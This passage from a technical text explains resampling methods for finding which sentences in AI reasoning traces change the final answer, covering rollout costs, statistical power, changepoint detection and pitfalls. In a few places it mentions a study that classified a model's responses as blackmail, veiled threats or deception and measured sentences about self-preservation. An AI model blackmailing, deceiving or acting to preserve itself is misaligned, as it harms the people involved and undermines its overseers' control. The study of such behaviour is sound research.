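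One set of rollouts can serve two comparisons. Rollouts from the prefix that ends with sentence 12 show what happens after sentence 12, and also what happens when the model is free to write something other than sentence 13. A trace with 144 sentences therefore needs about 144 sets of rollouts, not 288. But an error in one set affects the estimates for both sentences. If the set happens to contain too many correct answers, sentence 12 will look more helpful than it is, and sentence 13 less helpful.

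The researcher then extracts the answer from each rollout. A simple program can often do this for multiple-choice questions, but other outcomes usually need a second model. Bigelow and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash to extract the final answers. In the blackmail study, Macar and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the responses into six categories: explicit blackmail, veiled threats, whistleblowing, deception, professional appeals and acceptance. The categories affect what the study can detect. If explicit blackmail and veiled threats shared one category, a sentence that turned a veiled threat into an open one would appear to have no effect.

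Finally, the researcher drops the positions after the model has stated its answer. Rollouts from there mostly repeat the answer, so they use compute and add little information. Du and colleagues drop the step that gives the final answer and every position after it. Bogdan and colleagues analyze only the sentences before the point where more than 98% of rollouts agree. Their rule is safer when a model proposes an answer early and then checks it. In one of their traces, the model first proposed that a number had 20 binary digits, and later corrected this to 19. Dropping everything after the first proposed answer would have removed the correction.

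### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow and colleagues developed Forking Paths Analysis in 2024 to find single tokens that change an answer. They applied it to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from before reasoning models, and in six of their seven tasks they prompted it to think step by step. The procedure has four stages:

1. Generate a base response by greedy decoding, and record the probabilities of the likeliest tokens at each position.
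2. At each position, take up to ten tokens that each have a probability of at least 5%. Add each one to the prefix in turn and sample 30 continuations from it.
3. Extract the final answer from every continuation.
4. Compute an answer distribution for each token, then average these distributions, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, to get one for the position.

In the head-of-state example, suppose the model has written "The current year is" and gives 2021 a probability of 38% and 2024 a probability of 57%. No other token reaches 5%. The two probabilities become 40% and 60% when rescaled to add up to one. If 95% of continuations after 2021 and 4% of those after 2024 end in Queen Elizabeth, the share for the position is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.40.

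Adding the tokens by hand means far fewer rollouts are needed to study rare alternatives. A token with a probability of 5% gets 30 continuations, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 600 rollouts to produce that many.

Bigelow and colleagues also weight each continuation by its own probability, which is questionable. They sampled the continuations, so likely ones already appear more often, and the weighting counts their probability a second time. The weighting would be correct in a sum over every possible continuation. With samples, it can also let one short, very probable continuation outweigh the other 29. A plain average over the 30 avoids both problems.

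Bigelow and colleagues analyzed 30 questions for each task, using about a million tokens, or $2, per base response. They looked for changepoints, where the answer distribution shifts abruptly and stays shifted. They also calculated a survival rate, explained below.

| Task | What the model does | Responses with a changepoint | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | tracks whether a coin is heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
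| LastLetter | joins the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | solves multiple-choice word problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | solves grade-school word problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | answers exam questions in many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | combines several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | writes a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

One HotpotQA question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common among the continuations until the 34th token, where the base response named Mia Sara, who was born on that day in 1967. From then on, nearly all continuations gave Mia Sara as the answer, so another false statement later in the response, that she had appeared in a particular film, had little effect on the outcome.

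In a physics question from MMLU, the model wrote an equation that works out to 8.9 m/s², the correct answer. It then wrote 9.8 m/s², the familiar figure for gravity on Earth, and the distribution collapsed onto that answer. Just before, the model had given "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%. Some other forks were in places no reader would suspect. In a word problem about electricity use, the most common answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening parenthesis and $504 if it was "by". (The correct answer was 21.)

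A changepoint can mark the model stating its answer rather than a step in its reasoning. In many LastLetter responses, the distribution over answers stayed uncertain until the model wrote its final answer, then concentrated on that answer. The 63% for that task includes such changepoints. AQuA and MMLU also had many changepoints near the end of responses.

The survival rate measures something different, namely how likely a response is to get from beginning to end without the model picking a token that would greatly change the answer distribution. At each position, the hazard *h* is the total probability of the tokens whose answer distributions lie more than 0.6 from that of the base token. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, so with two possible answers, 0.6 means a shift of about 42 percentage points. The standard formula for survival up to position *t* is

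S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_t)

With a hazard of 5% at each of 20 positions, survival is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. (The formula printed in the paper is 1 minus the product of the hazards. That would rise as the text gets longer, whereas the survival curves in the paper fall, so it is probably a misprint.)

Bigelow and colleagues conclude from the low survival rates that a single response is an unstable guide to what a model will answer. The CoinFlip result is a reason for caution, because the average survival rate was only 20% even though the answer was nearly certain from the start in most of those responses. These findings would be hard to reconcile if the probabilities were exact. The share for a position is an average over the possible next tokens, so a share of 98% is compatible with a token that has a 5% probability and would lower the share by 42 points. But once the model has picked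 a different token, the share is close to 100%, and another such token later is almost impossible. Many of the CoinFlip hazards may therefore be estimation errors, and the extra weighting is one possible cause.

### The sentence-level pipeline

For each sentence in a trace, Bogdan and colleagues sampled 100 rollouts from the prefix just before it. Each rollout begins with whatever sentence the model wrote in place of the original. Unlike Bigelow and colleagues, they didn't force any alternatives, so their method doesn't need token probabilities.

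Counterfactual importance uses only the rollouts whose first sentence has a similarity score below 0.8 with the original sentence. A small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, converts each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the score compares these embeddings. Bogdan and colleagues compare the answers from the selected rollouts with the answers from rollouts that continue the next prefix, which includes the original sentence.

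The filter can remove most of the data. If 92 of the 100 replacements have the same meaning as the original, only eight rollouts are left for the comparison, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable below about ten. Replacements for sentences that made plans or expressed doubt often differed in meaning, but replacements for calculations more often repeated the original, so the scores for calculations tend to rest on fewer rollouts.

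Embedding similarity is also a crude test of whether two mathematical sentences mean the same thing. "So the number has 19 digits" and "So the number has 20 digits" differ by one token and may well score above 0.8, and the filter would then discard the alternative that matters most. A heavily reworded sentence can score below 0.8 and count as different even though its meaning is the same. Anyone using the method should read a sample of pairs on both sides of the threshold, or have a language model judge whether the two sentences make the same claim.

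### What it costs

The published averages allow a rough estimate of the cost. Twenty traces with 144 sentences each, and 100 rollouts per sentence, come to 288,000 rollouts. A rollout from a random point in a trace generates about half the trace's length on average, or 2,104 tokens. The total is about 600 million generated tokens, which would cost about $1,200 at the $2 per million that Bigelow and colleagues paid for GPT-3.5. Resampling the same traces at every token instead of every sentence would take nearly 18 billion tokens.

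The number of tokens needed rises with the square of the trace's length, because a longer trace has more places to cut and the rollouts from it are longer. A single trace of 20,000 tokens would need about 690 million tokens at the same settings, more than all 20 traces above combined. Macar and colleagues call the amount of computation the main limitation of the approach, and consider it better suited to studying traces afterwards than to monitoring a model as it works. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) used 1.77 billion tokens on 100 multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters. They also developed methods that need fewer rollouts.

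These figures don't include reading the prefixes. Each rollout starts from a prompt and, on average, half a trace, so 288,000 rollouts would require reading another 600 million tokens. Caching avoids nearly all of this. As a language model reads a text, it computes a set of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses again when processing later tokens. These numbers depend only on the token and the text before it, so the software can compute them once and reuse them for all 100 rollouts that share that text.

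Each prefix of a trace also contains all the shorter ones, so one pass through the trace covers them all. For the 20 traces, the model would have to read only about 84,000 tokens plus the prompts. However, caching doesn't reduce the number of new tokens, which make up most of the remaining cost. It can also introduce the small rounding differences that Matteson measured between re-fed and stored prefixes.

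### Mistakes that spoil the data

A common mistake is to put the partial trace in the wrong part of the chat template. Chat models learn from text with special markers that show where each turn begins and ends, and reasoning models usually have further markers around the trace. To continue a trace, the model must receive the prompt in the user's turn and the partial trace in its own turn, after the marker that opens the reasoning and without the one that closes it. If the researcher pastes the partial trace into the user's message, the model may comment on it as someone else's work. This error is easy to miss because the rollouts still contain reasoning and an answer. Du and colleagues avoid it by counting the template's formatting as part of the prefix. It is also safer to cut the recorded list of tokens than the text, because converting text back into tokens can split the last word differently.

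*Math-Shepherd* completed partial solutions with a different model from the one that wrote them. Du and colleagues object that this assumes a prefix is equally useful to both models. A stronger model might reach the correct answer from nearly every prefix, which would make a step that was crucial for the original model look unimportant. The same concern applies, to a lesser degree, to using a compressed version of the original model.

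Limiting the length of continuations can produce spurious effects. Bulut cut traces at points from 16 to 8,192 tokens and sampled four continuations from each, allowing 1,024 tokens for further reasoning and 512 for the answer. The small model Ministral-3 3B seemed to have clear breakthroughs partway through its traces, where its success rate suddenly rose. When Bulut raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from a prefix of only 16 tokens. The apparent breakthroughs were the points where the rest of the solution became short enough to fit within the original limit.

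Bulut then compared continuing a trace with starting again, using the same total number of tokens. Across 89 problems and two small models, only one of the 178 problem-model pairs met the criteria for a prefix that gave the model something a fresh start could not. Most resampling studies don't need a test this strict, because a sentence can greatly change what happens next in its own trace even if a fresh attempt would often succeed too. But the result shows that a rise in value along a trace is hard to interpret if many rollouts reached the token limit.

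*Forking Fast* also limited its continuations, to 400 tokens for the ordinary model and 1,536 for the reasoning model. This may have done little harm, because multiple-choice questions need less reasoning than competition mathematics. Reporting how many rollouts went unfinished at each prefix would help show whether it did. Discarding the unfinished rollouts could still bias the results, because rollouts that finish within the limit may reach different answers from those that need more tokens.

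Errors in reading the answers can also look like real effects. If a program treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, a sentence that leads the model to switch from fractions to decimals will seem to change the answer. Du and colleagues checked for such failures by comparing each response's official score with the score of rollouts from the complete response, which should agree. They excluded responses that failed this check or had fewer than ten rollouts at the last step. This removed up to 2% of all responses and, depending on the model, between 1% and 6% of those marked incorrect. The rate is higher among incorrect responses, as expected, since a correct answer that the program fails to read is marked incorrect.

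Two simple checks catch many of these mistakes. Rollouts from the prompt alone should give the same answer distribution as ordinary runs of the model, and rollouts from the end of the trace should nearly always give the base trace's answer. If either check fails, the problem is probably in the procedure.

### Who can run a study

Resampling requires the raw trace and a way to make the model continue from part of it. Forking Paths Analysis also needs the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Bigelow and colleagues could use GPT-3.5 because OpenAI offered a version that continued any given text and returned these probabilities. Bogdan, Macar, Du and Bulut all used reasoning models with public weights, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Anyone with enough computing power can run these models and control every token of the prefix.

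The leading commercial models are much harder to study this way. As of early 2026, the standard interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google returned summaries of their models' reasoning and did not let customers have the model continue from a truncated raw trace. These rules change often, so the current documentation is worth checking. A summary can't replace the trace, because the model didn't use the summary to write its answer. Outside researchers therefore have to study open models and argue that the results carry over, or get special access from the company.

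People without the computing power to generate rollouts can analyze published ones. Bogdan and Macar have published their code and their mathematics rollouts, and Du and colleagues have published theirs. These are enough to compare measures of importance or try out statistical methods, but only for the models and problems in the original studies.

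## Separating real effects from sampling noise

Two sets of rollouts from the same prefix rarely contain the same number of each answer. If a model reaches answer A half the time, one set of 50 rollouts might contain 22 such answers and the next 29. If the two sets came from neighboring prefixes, this difference would look like a 14-percentage-point jump. Every estimate of a step's effect contains some sampling error, and a large error is more likely to appear somewhere in a trace with a hundred or more steps.

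### The error of a single comparison

Each rollout either ends in the chosen outcome or doesn't, so the count behaves like a count of heads in coin tosses. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) gives the variance of a value estimated from N independent rollouts:

Var(V̂) = V(1 − V) / N

An estimate of the probability V from n rollouts has a standard error of √(V(1 − V)/n), which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. It is largest when V is 0.5, where 50 rollouts give a standard error of 0.07. The formula requires the rollouts to be independent. A script that restarts the random number generator with the same seed for every batch breaks this requirement, because it repeats the same rollouts and counts them as new.

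A jump is the difference between two estimates, and their variances add up. The standard error of a jump is therefore √(2V(1 − V)/N), or 0.10 for a value of 0.5 and 50 rollouts per prefix. A conventional test at the 5% level calls a jump significant if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means more than 0.196. But a true jump of exactly 0.196 would pass only half the time, since the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. To pass 80% of the time, the true jump must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest jump that the test can detect with this reliability, known as 80% power, is

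δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2V(1 − V)/N) = 2.8 × 0.10 = 0.28

Solving for N gives the number of rollouts needed at each prefix:

N = 2 × 2.8² × V(1 − V) / δ²

Detecting a jump of 0.1 from a value of 0.5 takes 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 392 resamples at each of the two positions compared. Halving the jump quadruples the number needed.

| Rollouts per prefix | Smallest jump detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
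| 8 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.20 |
| 392 | 0.10 |
| 1,568 | 0.05 |

The table assumes the worst case, a value near 0.5. Du and colleagues calculate that 50 rollouts can detect a jump of about 0.17 if the value is near 0.1.

Many real steps have smaller effects than this. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of a correct answer along traces from three reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. With 16 rollouts per prefix, they could distinguish only 2.3% to 24.0% of the changes between neighboring prefixes from zero, depending on the model. In one trace from Qwen3-14B, the probability fell from 0.89 to 0.19, yet no single step had a statistically significant effect. The average change was about −0.05, which would take roughly 1,600 rollouts per prefix to detect.

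The total drop of 0.70 in that trace is easy to detect, since it is more than five standard errors even with 16 rollouts at each end. A researcher can therefore know that a line of reasoning went wrong without knowing where. To train a model to reject bad steps, Xiong and colleagues marked the first step at which the value was confidently below a fixed fraction of its starting level. This is a sensible way to label training data, but the marked step may have lowered the value no more than the steps before it.

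### Testing every step

Traces in *Thought Anchors* average 144 sentences, which allows about 144 tests per trace. At the 5% level, these tests would produce 144 × 0.05 = 7.2 false alarms on average if no sentence had any effect. Because neighboring sentences share a set of rollouts, false alarms often come in pairs, such as a sentence that seems harmful followed by one that seems helpful. A dip at a single prefix is a reason to sample that prefix again.

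The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It uses each test's p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the step had no effect. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × q

then accepts the k smallest. Here q is the share of false alarms that the researcher will tolerate among the accepted results. If only one of the 144 sentences has an effect and q is 0.05, its p-value has to be below about 0.05/144 = 0.00035, which requires an estimate 3.58 standard errors from zero. With 50 rollouts per prefix, 80% power then requires a jump of (3.58 + 0.84) × 0.10 = 0.44. The correction removes most of the false alarms, but it also removes most of the real effects.

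### Pooling neighboring prefixes

Du and colleagues avoid this dilemma by pooling rollouts from many prefixes. Their method assumes that the value stays flat between changepoints and jumps at each one. Under this assumption, steps inside a flat segment have no effect, and the step at a changepoint has an advantage equal to the jump. If a segment lasts 25 steps, with 50 rollouts per step, all 1,250 rollouts estimate the same value. Comparing two such segments can detect a jump of about 0.06.

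To find the segments, Du and colleagues score each possible segment by how poorly a single rate fits all its rollouts. If K of the N rollouts in a segment end in the chosen outcome, and p̂ = K/N, the cost is

C = −[K ln p̂ + (N − K) ln(1 − p̂)]

This is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed results when the rate is p̂. Adding a boundary can only reduce the total cost, because two rates fit the data at least as well as one. Each boundary therefore carries a penalty λ, and the best division into m segments is the one that minimizes

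C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₘ + λ(m − 1)

An algorithm called PELT, for Pruned Exact Linear Time, finds this minimum quickly by discarding boundaries that cannot belong to the best solution.

Suppose five prefixes have a value of 0.5 and the next five a value of 0.7, with 50 rollouts each and counts that match these rates exactly. One segment with a rate of 0.6 has a negative log-likelihood of 336.5. Two segments have a total of 173.3 + 152.7 = 326.0, a reduction of 10.5. This exceeds a penalty of 6, so the algorithm keeps the boundary. If each level lasted for only two prefixes, the reduction would be 4.2, and the algorithm would treat the whole stretch as flat.

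Du and colleagues chose the penalty by simulation. For each combination of model and benchmark, they generated 1,000 series with no jumps and took the smallest penalty that produced a false boundary in at most 2% of them. Longer traces have more places for a false boundary, so they need a larger penalty. The penalty was 5 for grade-school problems, where traces had a median of 11 to 15 steps, and 8 for competition problems, where traces had about 300 steps. At a penalty of 6, the algorithm finds a jump of 0.1 in 54% of cases when there are 10 prefixes on each side of the jump, and in 96% when there are 25.

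A boundary shows that the level changed, but the change may be too small to matter. Du and colleagues call a step consequential only if its jump is larger than 0.1. They describe their uncertainty about the level of each segment with a Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a rate:

p ~ Beta(1 + K, 1 + N − K)

They draw 100,000 pairs of levels, one from the segment before the boundary and one from the segment after it. The boundary passes if at least 95% of the pairs differ by more than 0.1 and the central 95% of the differences exclude zero. In the example above, about 99% of the pairs differ by more than 0.1, so the boundary passes. A rise from 0.50 to 0.65 with the same number of rollouts would fail, because only about 87% of the pairs would differ by that much. It would need roughly ten prefixes on each side to pass.

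Finally, the jump must belong to a single step. Du and colleagues try every position for the boundary in the two segments beside it, and discard the boundary if more than one position has a cost within 2 units of the lowest. Moving the boundary by one prefix puts 50 rollouts in the wrong segment, which raises the cost by about 4 units if the segments' levels are 0.5 and 0.7, but by only about 1 unit if they are 0.5 and 0.6. Small jumps therefore tend to fail this test even when they are clearly real.

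For the base trace's own answer, PELT found 17,310 boundaries. Of these, 10,061 met the size requirement, and 7,563 of those also had a single location. The median jump among these 7,563 was about 0.31, and based on the probabilities assigned to them, only about 16 should be jumps of 0.1 or less. A trace with no labeled steps can still contain many smaller effects, so "no consequential step" does not mean that no step had an effect.

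### How reliable the labels are

Du and colleagues compared their procedure with separate tests of each step, using simulated traces in which they knew the answer. For a fair comparison, they used both methods to test for jumps larger than 0.1. The ranges cover four combinations of model and reasoning mode.

| Method | Finds a jump of 0.15 | Finds a jump of 0.20 | Finds a jump of 0.30 | Flat traces with a false label |
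|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changepoint procedure | 46–54% | 73–77% | 96% | 0.01–0.04% |
| Separate z-tests | 18–19% | 38–42% | 81–82% | 14–25% |
| z-tests with Benjamini–Hochberg | at most 1.3% | at most 4.8% | at most 33% | at most 0.2% |

The simulated traces contained clean jumps between flat levels, which is what the changepoint procedure assumes. Real traces may be messier, and nobody knows their true jumps. Du and colleagues therefore also checked whether their labels replicate. They randomly split the 50 rollouts from each prefix into two halves of 25, selected steps using one half, and tested the selected steps on the other. These are the results when the outcome is the trace's own answer:

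| Model | Changepoint labels that replicate | z-test flags that replicate | Jump size in the second half, changepoints | Jump size in the second half, z-tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, no thinking | 98.9% | 30.3% | 98% of the original | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B, no thinking | 98.4% | 28.9% | 97% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 98.7% | 26.9% | 98% | 44% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 97.1% | 10.3% | 96% | 15% |

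With correctness included as an outcome, 97% to 99% of changepoint labels replicate, compared with 10% to 36% of z-test flags. A flag caused by noise alone would pass a second test at the 5% level about one time in twenty, so the 10% figure is close to what chance would produce. The direction of the effect agrees between the two halves for over 98% of changepoint labels but for only 51% to 69% of z-test flags, where chance would give 50%.

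The two methods agree about large effects. Between 86% and 93% of the consequential steps had a z-test flag at most one step away. But the z-tests flagged three to ten times as many steps in total. To check whether the extra flags were real effects that the changepoint procedure had missed, Du and colleagues counted the flags inside segments that the procedure considered flat. They found 1.17 times as many as noise alone produced in a matched simulation, so most of these flags were probably noise.

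A label that replicates reflects a stable feature of the trace, but it may still describe that feature incorrectly, mainly when the value changes gradually. Du and colleagues simulated ramps in which the value rose by the same amount at each step. Their procedure labeled a single step as consequential in 81% of five-step ramps and 67% of ten-step ramps. A split-half test would not catch this error, because both halves contain the ramp and tend to produce the same wrong label.

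It is uncertain how often this happens. Between 11% and 15% of the segments treated as flat had a detectable trend, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Du and colleagues also searched for runs of small jumps in the same direction, which should appear when an algorithm approximates a ramp with flat segments. They found such runs in 2% to 6% of traces for correctness and in 4% to 13% for the trace's own answer, with the highest figure for the thinking model. The true share could be higher, because a steep ramp can be split into larger jumps that this search would miss. Before attributing a jump to one sentence, it is worth plotting the values around it and sampling a few hundred extra rollouts on either side.

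The procedure also misses any effect that lasts for only one prefix, because a segment must contain at least two. If a model makes a damaging mistake and corrects it in the next step, the procedure labels neither step. Such spikes were rare in this data, with fewer than one for every 200 consequential steps. When a change lasts three to five steps before reversing, the procedure labels both ends about 99% of the time.

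The changepoint method in *Forking Paths* handles ramps better because each segment can have a slope, so a steady climb can be fitted as one segment instead of a jump. Bigelow and colleagues counted a trace as having a changepoint if, given the data, at least one changepoint was more than nine times as probable as none. But they first reduced each answer distribution to a single number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the response. If a model starts out evenly divided among three answers, a distribution that favors A and one that favors B equally strongly are the same distance from the start, so a switch from one to the other would not change that number.

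### Smoothing with fewer rollouts

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues instead use changepoints to estimate the whole curve of answer distributions from fewer rollouts. They first checked whether the variation between repeated measurements is ordinary sampling noise. If it is, the error should fall in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of rollouts per position. Quadrupling the rollouts would then halve the error, and plotting error against S on logarithmic axes would give a straight line with a slope of −0.5. For two questions with 1,000 rollouts at every position, they measured a slope of −0.49. On the full set of 100 questions, the slope was −0.48 both for Llama 3 8B, sampled at every token, and for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, sampled at every sentence. With enough rollouts, most of the small wiggles in the curves disappeared and the sharp forks remained.

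Their method divides the curve at changepoints with PELT, using a cost that allows for more than two answers. Within each segment, it averages the counts from nearby positions, giving closer positions more weight. This lets the curve drift slowly inside a segment, whereas Du and colleagues keep each segment flat. They choose the penalty and the averaging width by cross-validation, using the settings that best predict held-out rollouts.

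Bigelow and colleagues express the benefit as the number of times more rollouts one would need for the same accuracy without smoothing:

| Rollouts per position | Llama, every fourth token | Llama, every token | Reasoning model, every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0× | 22.1× | 4.9× |
| 30 | 3.3× | 7.3× | 3.1× |
| 100 | 1.0× | 1.6× | 1.1× |

With smoothing, 30 rollouts per sentence give estimates about as accurate as 93 without it. At 100 rollouts per sentence, the number used in *Thought Anchors*, smoothing hardly helps. Smoothing helps most when the positions are close together, because neighboring tokens have nearly the same answer distribution and their data can be pooled.

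These are averages over whole curves, most of which are flat. Smoothing still helped near forks where the distribution moved by at least 0.10 in total variation. At a threshold of 0.15 it no longer helped, and at 0.20 the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones, although only 21 questions had forks that large. Someone looking for the most important steps in a trace should therefore use smoothing to decide where to look, then run the saved rollouts there. Sampling fewer positions is riskier. With 30 rollouts per position, the error near forks rose from 0.07 when sampling every fourth token to 0.16 when sampling every sixteenth, where the method in effect missed the fork.

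The smoothed curves also have 90% intervals that are much too narrow. On the questions used to develop the method, these intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time. A likely reason is that they treat the pooled counts as samples from one distribution, which understates the error when the distribution drifts. Bigelow and colleagues recommend using the point estimates alone.

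They also found that ruptures, a popular library for changepoint detection, replaces a user's custom cost function with a least-squares cost if the function doesn't build on the library's own base class. The library gives no warning, and the replacement can greatly change the number of segments at a given penalty. Their final estimates barely depended on the choice of cost because cross-validation adjusted the penalty to match, but a study with a fixed penalty would not have that protection. Running the software on simulated data with known jumps should catch this kind of error.

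### Small groups and KL divergence

Studies that measure importance as a KL divergence have an extra problem. A signed difference between two estimates averages zero when a step has no effect, because chance pushes it up as often as down. A divergence can't be negative, so chance always pushes it up. If both groups come from the same distribution over k answers, with n₁ rollouts in one group and n₂ in the other, the expected estimate is approximately

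(k − 1)/2 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

If two groups of n₁ and n₂ samples come from the same distribution over k answers, sampling noise alone produces an average divergence of about (k − 1)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)/2 between them. The derivation approximates the divergence by taking the squared difference between the two groups' frequencies for each answer, dividing it by the answer's true probability p, and halving the sum over all answers. The average squared difference for an answer is p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), so dividing by p and summing gives (k − 1)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), and halving that gives the formula. The approximation assumes that each answer appears at least a few times in both groups.

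If 100 rollouts contain the step, a step with no effect will on average have these scores:

| Rollouts without the step | Two possible answers | Six possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 30 | 0.022 | 0.108 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.275 |

In the counting example, the step about zero had a true resampling importance of 0.092. With six possible answers and 30 rollouts in the comparison group, sampling noise alone would give a step with no effect a higher estimated importance than that on average.

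In the blackmail study by Macar and colleagues, sentences about self-preservation had content-absent effects of about 0.001 to 0.003. With two outcomes and 100 rollouts in each group, the bias formula predicts a score of 0.010 from noise alone. Lower scores are possible if nearly all rollouts end in the same outcome, because the formula then overstates the bias. The scores support the conclusion that the effect was small, but the difference between 0.001 and 0.003 is too small to interpret.

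The bias also distorts comparisons between types of sentences. In Bogdan and colleagues' data, calculations tend to have smaller comparison groups than plans, which should have raised the calculations' counterfactual importance. Plans still scored higher, so the bias alone can't explain that result.

Empty categories make the problem worse because the constant that researchers add to every count to avoid an infinite divergence can largely determine the result. Suppose an answer appears in 5 of 100 rollouts without a step and in none of the 100 with it. If there are two possible answers, adding 1 gives a divergence of 0.058, adding 0.5 gives 0.082, and adding 0.01 gives 0.263. The signed difference, computed from the raw counts, is 0.05. Total variation also avoids infinite values, but like the divergence, it is biased upward because it can't be negative.

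Shuffling gives a fairer baseline for any of these measures. The researcher pools the answers from both groups, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the score. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large the score tends to be when the step has no effect. The real score is convincing only if it exceeds nearly all of the shuffled ones.

Random baselines also help show whether a method has picked out the right steps. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares the parts of a text that a method marks as important with randomly chosen parts of the same size. It tests 120 combinations of models, reasoning tasks and measures at the level of reasoning steps. On the measure of how much a model's output suffers when the chosen parts are removed, raw scores and random comparisons led to different verdicts in 44% of cases. In 92% of those disagreements, the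 raw score looked good because removing almost any part damaged the output, but the method did not clearly beat random choice.

Signed differences have no upward bias, but they are still noisy when filtering leaves few rollouts. In the counting example, the model writes the step about zero 70% of the time, so 100 rollouts from the prefix before it contain about 30 with a different step. The estimate of counterfactual importance is then 0.50, give or take 0.18. If the model wrote the step 98% of the time, only two rollouts would remain on average. With exactly two, the estimated value without the step can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. There is also a 13% chance that none of the 100 rollouts would contain a different step. Getting 30 that do would take about 1,500 rollouts from that one prefix.

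### Why the largest jump shrinks

Papers about reasoning traces often show the sentence with the largest estimated effect, but that sentence usually ranks first partly by luck. In a 144-step trace where no step has any effect and the value stays at 0.5, the largest estimated jump will typically be almost 0.3 with 50 rollouts per prefix and about 0.2 with 100.

Reporting only significant effects also exaggerates the real ones. A step with a true jump of 0.10, measured with a standard error of 0.10, passes the test only if its estimate exceeds 0.196, which happens about 17% of the time. The estimates that pass average 0.25, two and a half times the true effect. This explains why the jumps flagged by z-tests shrank so much in the second half of Du and colleagues' data.

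The remedy is to draw new rollouts for the selected step and estimate its effect from those alone. This takes little compute because only two prefixes need new rollouts. Pooling the new rollouts with the old ones leaves some of the original luck in the estimate. Bulut, for example, looked for points in a trace where at least three of four continuations succeeded. A prefix with a true success rate of 50% has a 31% chance of meeting that standard. For some of these cases, he sampled four more continuations and required at least six successes out of eight in total, which a 50% prefix reaches 14% of the time. But if such a prefix has already met the first standard, its chance of passing the combined test is 39%. Requiring at least three successes among the four new continuations would lower this to 31%.

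Bulut extended 148 cases from four attempts to eight. He had chosen these cases for their mixed results, so the combined counts could exaggerate how many were truly uncertain. To check, he looked at the four new attempts separately. In 58% of cases, they also contained one to three successes, so the mixed results were not just a product of how he had selected the cases.

### Rollouts, traces and problems

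Resampling studies produce so many rollouts that their conclusions can look more certain than they are. *Thought Anchors* used about 288,000 rollouts from 20 traces on ten problems. These give quite precise estimates of the effects of sentences in those traces, but much weaker evidence about how a type of sentence behaves in general, because traces and problems differ.

Suppose the average effect of planning sentences varies from trace to trace with a standard deviation s_b, and the sampling error within each trace is s_w. With T traces, the variance of the overall average is

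s_b²/T + s_w²/T

More rollouts per trace reduce s_w but leave s_b unchanged. If s_b is 0.10 and T is 20, the standard error can't fall below 0.10/√20 = 0.022, however many rollouts each trace gets. This minimum may be higher in practice, because Bogdan and colleagues took two traces from each problem, and traces on the same problem are probably similar.

A bootstrap over problems takes this into account. The researcher draws a new set of problems at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result using all their traces and rollouts. The spread of the results over many draws gives the interval. Xiong and colleagues did this for the share of step-to-step changes that they could distinguish from zero. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the share was 18.7%, with a 95% interval from 2.9% to 47.2%.

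With a fixed budget, it can therefore be better to study more traces with fewer rollouts each. Macar and colleagues went furthest in this direction in their study of job applications, using one rollout per sentence. The change across a sentence is then −1, 0 or 1, and its average over 500 similar sentences from different traces has a standard error of at most about 0.03. This design averages out the differences between traces, but the study covers only eight résumés, and the blackmail study covers only one scenario. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments concern specific prompts and that they did not study self-preservation beyond such cases.

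Screening problems by difficulty limits what the results apply to and affects the size of the effects found. A study limited to problems that a model solves 25% to 75% of the time will tend to find larger effects than one that includes easy problems. When the chance of success is 50%, a sentence can raise or lower it by up to 50 points, but when the chance is 95%, a sentence can raise it by only 5. Bulut, who also screened his problems for difficulty, reports how many of his 178 cases had each pattern but gives no uncertainty interval for how common the patterns are in general.

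### What to report

A reader can judge a resampling study if it includes:

- the number of rollouts per prefix and the smallest jump they can reliably detect
- the number of steps tested and how the study controls false alarms, including the penalty and minimum jump size for changepoints
- the number of rollouts left at each step after filtering
- for KL divergences, the constant added to empty counts and the average score after shuffling
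- new estimates, from fresh rollouts, for any step that the study singles out
- plots of the values around those steps, so that gradual changes are visible
- the number of traces and problems, with intervals from resampling the problems
- the rules for choosing problems and traces, and how many each rule excluded

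## Which steps change the answer

Two groups have used resampling to find which kinds of step matter in mathematical reasoning, and their results only partly agree. Bogdan and colleagues found the largest effects in sentences that state plans or express doubt. Du and colleagues found that only about one step in fifty has a clear effect. In their data, the most influential kinds of step depend on whether the model reaches the right answer and whether its thinking mode is on.

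### Plans, doubts and calculations

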